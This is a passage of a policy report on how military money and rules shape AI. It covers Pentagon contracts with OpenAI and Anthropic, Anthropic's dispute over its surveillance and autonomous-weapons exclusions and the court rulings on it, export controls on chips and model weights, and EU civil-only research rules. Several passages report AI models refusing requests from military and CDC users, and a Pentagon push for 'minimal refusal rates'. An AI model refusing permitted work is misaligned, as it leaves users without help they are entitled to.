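Each ceiling covers two years, so OpenAI and Anthropic together could receive at most about $200 million a year. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the two companies' combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) at $100 billion by July 2026. Their combined yearly ceiling is about 0.2% of that. The share was larger when the companies signed, because they were earning much less then.

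The Pentagon may also spend far less than the ceiling. HigherGov shows that it initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, then extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar. By the end of March 2026, it had committed 1% of the $200 million maximum, though classified orders might not appear in the database. HigherGov also lists a separate $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", signed in October 2025, which is more than the Pentagon had committed under the larger deal.

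These sums are too small to explain why the models exist. The Pentagon's money probably made almost no difference to pretraining, but it may make a substantial difference to work that only the military wants, such as testing a model on military tasks or placing engineers with a command. The first payment to OpenAI came from the Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation budget, so official tables would record it as military research, even though private investors and customers paid for nearly all of the research behind the product.

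The companies gain influence over a large customer's plans and a chance at later contracts. OpenAI has also been willing to give up revenue to win government users. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company agreed to waive its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for federal, state, local and tribal governments and to halve their usage charges.

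The contract sums don't measure all of the Pentagon's influence, because it can also tell its other suppliers which companies to avoid. In its lawsuit, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million.

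### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The company had also passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

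In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to a legal summary on LexBlog, the Pentagon wanted no limits on use beyond those in statute.

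Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee, so a use could be lawful and still do harm. He also argued that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so serious. He presented both limits as judgments about how the model behaves and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

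The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how the military uses Claude. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. A commander would have good reason to worry about a supplier whose permission might be needed during a battle, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president.

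Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he told officials that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Anthropic could not have stopped it by technical means, because once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed Claude Gov, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It could enforce its two exclusions only through the contract.

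Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

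Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon kept the right to use Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

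### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws that let it exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and the courts disagreed on almost everything.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
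|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
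| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The courts were interpreting different definitions of a supply chain risk. The 2010 law defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law uses the looser word "manipulate". Congress had hackers and foreign spies in mind when it passed the earlier law, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it mentioned foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

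In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might use hidden access to disable Claude during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of the company. Lin thought officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

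In the other case, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied on restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. This argument is better than the one about hidden access, because a model trained to refuse will do so without anyone at the company intervening. Katsas also thought that the president and the secretary, not judges, should decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

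The majority's most important step was to remove motive from the test. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, whether for good or bad reasons. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its criticism of the ruling is not neutral.

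Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Her objection is strong. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is unpredictable in this sense, including those the Pentagon chose instead. A better argument for the majority is that Anthropic had shown it would hold to a limit the Pentagon did not want. But on that reading the law covers disagreements over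 terms as well as sabotage, and the Pentagon can already handle such disagreements through ordinary procurement by buying from someone else.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

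By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so that designation remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

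### The terms that other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it nevertheless rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

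The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the company's red lines. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits nothing if none of them requires it. Warren notes that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

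OpenAI replies that the contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing them, but the sentence about human control has no date.

On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their agreement that prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The wording may still allow surveillance that collects Americans' data incidentally, and Warren has asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow this.

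OpenAI also relies on its control of the cloud service and the safety systems, and on staff with security clearances who work alongside the military. It argues that these controls make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and it could be right, since Anthropic had only its contract. But the blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides in the negotiations believed a company that has agreed to all legal uses may not deliberately build its safety system to refuse a legal request. If they were right, the controls could stop only what the law already forbids.

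The released version of the February agreement has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

The Pentagon had also wanted OpenAI's models to refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract amendment obtained by The Intercept. OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not include it.

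The evidence conflicts on which version was signed. The Intercept asked only for final documents, none it received was marked as a draft, and another document suggests that both parties agreed to an amendment with the same number on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is some reason for caution about its account. But OpenAI's own explanation confirms the most important point, that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

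Civilian buyers complain about refusals too. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that avoids questions about dangerous diseases is as much of a nuisance to a public health laboratory as one that avoids questions about explosives is to an army.

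In May 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. They are OpenAI, Google, the startup Reflection, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), the chipmaker Nvidia, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. All eight agreements allow "lawful operational use". Warren complains that the Pentagon has not shown Congress the contracts. She has asked whether the terms are the same for all eight, whether any company received narrower language that officials had refused to offer Anthropic, and why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

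### How a contract moves the line

Before these deals, some companies had already opened their models to more military work by changing their own policies. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance and for technology mainly meant to injure people. Neither change required public money or a new model. The companies had set these limits themselves and could remove them whenever they liked.

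Anthropic objected to particular uses, whichever department paid for them, so its exclusions don't follow the line between civilian and military. The company allowed offensive cyber operations, which are plainly military, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, which a police force or a civilian agency could also carry out.

Civilian users also lost access because of the dispute. Trump's order covered the whole government, so the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services all began ending their use of Claude, although none of them had asked to use it in weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Within two months, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Private money paid for Claude before and after the ban, so no one could have predicted from its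 funding which agencies would have access.

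## How do export controls separate civilian from military AI?

A company that sells AI abroad has to follow export law, whatever its contracts allow. Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). Governments use them partly to keep military technology from rivals, so officials have to decide which civilian products would help a rival's military.

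### Lists and end uses

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses those of dual-use items. In export law, "dual-use" refers to civilian goods, software and technology that could contribute to conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction, according to a 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

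Officials control dual-use items in two ways. The first is a list that describes products by their technical properties, such as the speed of a chip. Anyone exporting a product that fits one of the descriptions needs a licence for certain destinations. An engineer can usually tell from a data sheet whether a product fits.

The second is an end-use control, which can apply to unlisted products and depends on who the buyer is or what they will do with the product. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, for example, exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if they know it is for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items.

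Neither method depends on who paid to develop the product. Two equally fast chips need the same licence even if the Pentagon funded one and venture capitalists funded the other. SIPRI points out that research funded under a "dual-use" call does not automatically fall under export controls.

A few entries on the State Department's list of military items depend on who funded the item. One covers electronic equipment still in development with Defense Department money, but the department can exempt equipment from that entry by stating in the contract that it is for both civilian and military use.

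### Chips and rented computing

BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the controls. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

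A chip's speed doesn't indicate whether it will be used for civilian or military work. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the long-term goal as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to develop advanced models "for military and civilian purposes".

For years these rules covered shipping chips but not renting them out. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data centre to rent chips that it could not legally import. BIS admitted in 2023 that it was worried about this, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

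BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The rule also counts foreign subsidiaries of those companies, and BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as one. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives 17 February 2027 as the deadline for data centres that already provide this much computing to get a licence.

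The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report the sales. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

Lawyers call the data-centre rule an end-use control, but BIS bases it on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, not on whether the use is military. A Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore exceeds the limit, while a Chinese military institute that rents 500 doesn't, though other rules might stop the institute. Nationality and computing are easier to check than what a customer is training, and an army may later use a model that a company trained for shoppers. But the rule also restricts a great deal of civilian work.

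Guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 comes closer to a military test. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, foreign companies that train models for Chinese customers can be added to the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if nobody has broken an export rule. To use this power, officials need to find out what a model is for, and a customer concealing its purpose won't tell them.

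### Model weights

A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put the weights of some models on its control list for the first time. The entry, number 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips.

The entry covered closed models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It exempted all open-weight models and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemptions made some sense, since a foreign army has little need to steal a model when it can download a better one. But they also meant that anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, could have loosened the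 American rule by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

The threshold was far above the amount of computation most governments fund. A common estimate of the operations needed to pretrain a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 6% of the threshold. As an open-weight model, Apertus would have been exempt at any size.

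Training computation roughly indicates how capable a model is, but not how an army might use it. ChatBIT, the Chinese military research tool, was built on a version of Llama that was both open and far too small to reach the computation threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed entry 4E091 and the regulations' definition of "model weights". The EU has never put model weights on its dual-use list, though its 2025 update added some advanced computing chips.

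| Item | January 2025 rule, never enforced | US rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences worldwide, with exceptions | Licences for certain countries, including China and five newly added ones |
| Rented computing | Warning to cloud providers that train listed models for some foreign customers | Licences for chips in data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
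| Closed weights | Licences above 10^26 operations, unless a stronger open-weight model exists | No entry on the list |
| Open weights | No control | No control |

BIS can still restrict a particular model without listing it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

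The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But the exporter must "release" the technology, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that letting someone use a model does not release it. BIS had also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it.

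Private investors had paid for both models. The order cut off every customer, whether civilian or military, and did not depend on how the funder labeled the money.

### Research that needs no licence

Export law exempts much scientific research because scientists would struggle to work if they needed a licence for every conversation with a foreign colleague. The American and European exemptions are based on different ideas.

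In the United States, the dual-use rules don't apply to technology or software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. It can have a practical aim, and a Pentagon agency such as DARPA can pay for it. A university team loses the exemption if it agrees to keep its results secret, even if its money comes from the National Science Foundation.

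EU law exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". It also exempts information already in the public domain. A European engineer developing a listed technology may therefore need a licence to share unpublished designs with a colleague abroad, even if she plans to publish them. An American engineer in the same position would usually not need one.

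Universities can't always tell where basic research ends. Official guidance suggests using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how mature a technology is. At level 1, researchers have observed basic principles. At level 2, they have worked out a concept for using them, and at level 9, they have shown that a system works in operation. In most cases, work at levels 1 and 2 is exempt from export controls.

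SIPRI argues that this method works less well for research that is dual-use by design, in which funders and scientists plan for both civilian and military uses from the start. Such a project may already have a planned military application at level 1. The scale measures how far the work has progressed, but officials had been using it as a clue to whether the work had a practical aim. SIPRI wants governments to explain when the exemption applies to these projects.

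The argument is sound, but the problem may be smaller than it looks. A project can consider a military use without being "primarily directed" towards it, so a paragraph about defence applications in a grant proposal would not necessarily end the exemption. Projects that a defence ministry funds because it wants a particular capability are harder to classify.

An official who judged the pretraining of a foundation model by its aim might call it basic research, but one who judged it by technology readiness would not, because the finished model is well past level 2. The classification matters little at the moment, because without a control-list entry for model weights, there is usually no restriction to be exempt from.

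SIPRI describes four other challenges, two of which are about communication. People in different fields use "dual-use" to mean different things, and funding agencies that are new to military research often know little about export controls. SIPRI suggests that agencies could ask about export controls in their application forms or require applicants to have a compliance programme.

Another challenge is that research institutes set up many small companies to sell their results, and licensing officials find these companies hard to identify and advise. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *The Militarization of Technology*, also from SIPRI, make the same point about dual-use by design in general, which brings more companies and institutes into producing military equipment. The last challenge is that governments are adding research security policies, most of them voluntary, without deciding which risks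 these policies should cover and which export law should cover. Héau (2025), a SIPRI researcher, warns that universities already struggle to apply export controls and that the new requirements could make this worse.

All four would matter less if export controls depended on the source of funding, because an agency could then tell from its own budget which projects they covered. Under the present rules, somebody has to examine each project's technology, partners and likely users, and a small spin-off may have nobody who can do this.

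### Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors

The American exemption lets scientists with defence grants work openly with foreigners, including some whose employers do research for a rival's army. In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of how often this happens. Its staff looked for papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners.

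They found about 1,400 such papers published between June 2023 and June 2025. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The papers were supported by about 700 defence grants, whose value the committee put at more than $2.5 billion.

The dollar figure is the total value of the grants, not the cost of the joint work. The average grant was worth about $3.6 million and was acknowledged in two of these papers, so it probably paid for a lot of other research too. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that Pentagon money reached the Chinese authors, since each author may have had a different funder. The number of papers is better evidence, because anyone can check the acknowledgements and affiliations.

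A year earlier, the committee had made similar charges against the joint institutes that the University of California, Berkeley, and Georgia Tech ran with Chinese partners. Berkeley replied that its researchers do only work whose results they share openly around the world. Georgia Tech called the committee's report unsubstantiated and said that its work in China was about teaching students rather than research. Both universities nevertheless moved to end the partnerships.

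Berkeley's reply is convincing for the finished papers, because the Chinese military can read those without a co-author. It is weaker on what people learn from working together, such as which experiments failed and how to run the equipment. The committee's numbers can't show how much of this knowledge the co-authors shared, but they show that defence funding often produces research that is open to everyone.

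### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a science agency pays an American university to pretrain a language model, and the university has to decide what to do with it.

If a university publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the dual-use rules no longer apply to them. A foreign army can then download the model without a licence, and the university has no duty to find out who has downloaded it. The same would be true if the Pentagon had paid for the model and allowed publication.

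If the university sends a copy of the weights to a foreign partner but doesn't plan to publish them, the exemption for fundamental research doesn't apply. It can still send them to most countries without a licence, because the weights are not on the list. It would need a licence if the partner were on the Entity List or worked for the military intelligence service of a country such as China, or if BIS sent the university a letter like the one to Anthropic. A European university in the same position would need a licence if it knew that the copy was for military use in an embargoed country.

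Suppose a company founded by the university's researchers sells online access to a foreign army. The army never receives the weights, so on BIS's traditional view nothing has been exported. An allied army that uses the model to summarise documents would probably not need a licence. But if the company's engineers help that army build the model into a missile system, they are providing what the State Department calls a defence service and need its approval, even for an ally.

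The strictest rule in this example applies to the engineers' work on a weapon, whose military purpose is obvious. The loosest applies to the published model, although more armies can get it than any other version and the university can't take it back. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at other points in the supply chain.

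If the Pentagon replaced the science agency as the funder, the rules in all three cases would stay the same, but the terms of the grant could still change the outcome. For instance, if the Pentagon insisted on approving publications, the university might never release the weights, and the research would lose its exemption.

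## What happens when the law reserves research money for civilian use?

Export law mostly applies regardless of who paid for a technology, whereas the European Union's research rules limit what researchers may do with EU money. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, pays only for work with an "exclusive focus on civil applications", apart from an exception that took effect in December 2025. The EU funds military research through a separate programme, the European Defence Fund.

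### How reviewers apply the rule

The civil-only rule in Article 7(1) of the regulation that set up Horizon Europe depends on the purpose of the research. The European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), a guidance note for applicants, explains that the programme cannot fund research intended for military use. Research on dual-use technology may still qualify if the applicants intend it for civil applications.

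Under the rule, defence companies and armed forces may join a project if their part in it is purely civilian. The note's examples of past participants include the Swedish and Norwegian defence research agencies and the Italian defence ministry. Navies can work on maritime security projects because many of them also do civilian jobs, such as search and rescue.

Applicants confirm in their proposal that the research is exclusively civil and promise to follow export law if it involves dual-use items. Scientific reviewers then check the civil focus, and a project that fails gets no money. The Commission can check again during the project.

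Suppose two universities apply to pretrain the same language model on the same data, one to help doctors and civil servants who work in small European languages and the other to help army intelligence units. Reviewers can approve the first proposal and must reject the second, though the models would be interchangeable. If the first university publishes its model, the army can download it. The guidance covers the proposal and the life of the project, but not what other people do with the results.

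The rule barely affects pretraining, but it restricts adaptation, the stage at which a model becomes military. A team can't use a Horizon grant to fine-tune a model on battlefield reports or to test it with soldiers choosing targets, because the purpose of that work is obvious.

It also covers only Horizon Europe. OpenEuroLLM, the European consortium building open language models, gets its EU money from the Digital Europe Programme, which has different rules.

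### The exception for start-ups

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) created the first exception to Article 7(1). It became law in December 2025 as part of the ReArm Europe Plan, the EU's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The exception applies to the Accelerator, through which the European Innovation Council (EIC) gives grants to start-ups and small companies and buys shares in them.

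The Accelerator's ordinary grants and investments can now go to products with potential dual-use applications if they also advance civilian use. Its scale-up scheme, which makes larger investments in growing companies, can support critical defence technologies. The regulation encourages dual-use potential in these companies only "where appropriate", so a purely military product can qualify.

Defence start-ups had complained for years that raising money was hard, and according to the regulation's preamble, investors see them as risky. The European Defence Fund could not buy shares in them directly. Companies whose products might have both civilian and military uses were also unsure which EU programme would accept them.

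The Commission released the money in June 2026 by changing the EIC's work programme. Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* reports that a new €100 million scheme will invest €10 million to €30 million in each selected defence start-up. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reports that dual-use companies can get grants of up to €2.5 million as well as investment, and that AI is one of the eligible fields. Dual-use companies must show credible civilian and defence markets, while companies applying to the defence scheme need no civilian customers.

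The sum is small. Horizon Europe is worth more than €90 billion over seven years, so €100 million is about 0.1% of it.

The new money comes with tighter rules on who may apply. For defence technology, companies must be based in the EU, Ukraine or one of a few closely associated countries. A company under foreign control needs security guarantees that its host government has approved. For dual-use products, the Commission can choose to exclude some foreign participants. The rules for civilian projects stay the same.

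### Supercomputers and AI gigafactories

The same regulation may affect foundation models more through its changes to computing. It gave the Digital Europe Programme a general aim of supporting dual-use projects and added defence to the public services, such as health and education, that the programme helps to adopt AI.

It also expanded the programme's work on high-performance computing to include deploying and running AI factories and AI gigafactories. AI factories are computing centres, mostly built around EU-funded supercomputers, where researchers and companies can train models. Gigafactories are much larger versions for "the most complex, very large AI models". According to the preamble, defence is among the fields that need this computing, and gigafactories are expected to become key infrastructure for military AI. A third EU fund, which supports transport, energy and digital networks,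 may help pay for gigafactories.

The regulation reserves no computing time for armed forces, and a gigafactory could do only civilian work. But where the Commission restricts a dual-use call to companies under European control, it may apply the same restriction to the computing capacity that the call funds. A foreign-owned hospital supplier could then lose access to a machine because the machine has possible military uses.

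The regulation also opened the European Defence Fund to Ukraine, and lets one project draw on the fund and another EU programme at once, as long as they don't pay the same costs. A project can therefore have both a civilian grant and a military one. Separately, in October 2026 the Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million defence programme for small companies, which will also pay to adapt civilian technology for military use, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026).

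### The fight over the next programme

The larger change would come in 2028 with the €175 billion, seven-year successor to Horizon Europe that the Commission proposed in July 2025. The Commission had earlier suggested that only the EIC would be exempt from the civil-only rule, but the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, then confirmed that dual-use projects could get money across the programme, according to Science|Business, a research policy news service.

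That September, research ministers backed the idea, with conditions to limit it, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. In June 2026 the governments agreed on most of their negotiating position, but not on the budget. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) describes a text that makes "dual-use by design" one of the programme's general principles. The text also lets the EIC fund defence-focused innovation, up to a fixed share of the innovation budget.

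University associations dislike both parts. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) notes that the text provides for special calls for dual-use technology but also allows dual-use work everywhere else. It would prefer clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, especially in the part of the programme that funds basic science. CESAER (2026), an association of technical universities, complains that officials use "dual-use" too loosely for anyone to design a programme around it.

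The Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The committee wants a budget of €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Christian Ehler, who leads the Parliament's work on the main regulation, had earlier told Science|Business that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research. The full Parliament still has to approve the committee's position, and talks with the governments can't begin until the governments agree on their own position, including the budget.

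| Programme | Rule in December 2026 | Proposal for 2028 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, most grants | Civil applications only | Dual-use work allowed |
| EIC Accelerator | Dual-use products, and defence technology in the scale-up scheme | Dual-use products, and defence projects up to a cap |
| Digital Europe | Dual-use projects among its general aims | Merger into a new European Competitiveness Fund |
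| European Defence Fund | Defence research and development | Merger into the same new fund |

The European Parliament's *Draft report* (2026) on the competitiveness fund keeps a specific programme for defence research within the fund. The proposals would therefore keep military research as a category but abolish the rule that excludes it, and anything planned to be partly military, from the main research programme.

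### Civil clauses in Germany

Some research institutions have committed themselves to working only for peaceful purposes. This commitment, called a civil clause, covers an institution's research whoever pays for it. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, a 2025 paper by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues from the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists, traces the German clauses to the Technical University of Berlin, which opened in 1946. Its predecessor had helped to arm the Nazi state. The founders refused to call this a reopening, and they added a humanities faculty so that engineers would think about their responsibility to society.

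The 1954 convention of CERN, the international particle physics laboratory near Geneva, similarly bars the laboratory from any concern with "work for military requirements". DESY, a German accelerator centre, has a principle that its research serves peaceful goals.

These commitments are under pressure. DESY's directors asked in June 2024 whether theirs was still appropriate, and opponents started a petition. Bavaria went further that year with a law that forbids its universities to adopt civil clauses. Opponents challenged the law in the state's constitutional court.

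Civil clauses are usually voluntary declarations, so an institution that adopted one can drop it. Like the Horizon rule, they don't bind armies that download a university's published model.

### Japan's scientists and the defence ministry's fund

In Japan, the argument has been about whether scientists should accept military money. The Science Council of Japan, the official body representing the country's scientists, pledged in 1950 never to take part in research for war and made a similar statement in 1967.

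In 2015 the defence ministry set up a fund that invited universities to propose research with likely uses in defence equipment. According to Altmann and colleagues, the ministry had never directly funded university research. After a long debate, the council reaffirmed both pledges in 2017. It called for more money for civilian research, where scientists could work independently and publish without restriction, but did not ask the government to cancel the fund.

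The council objected largely to government intervention in the research, which a civilian ministry could also attempt. A defence ministry that let scientists choose their methods and publish everything would satisfy much of that objection, but not the older pledge against research for war.

### Research can change without changing its label

Reviewers who check a proposal's purpose may miss a gradual shift in what researchers choose to study. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, looked for such a shift in Estonia, which borders Russia, after war began in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2014. They used 17,952 records of research projects from 2000 to 2019, of which 6,397 date from 2014 or later. The records include Estonian, European and private funding.

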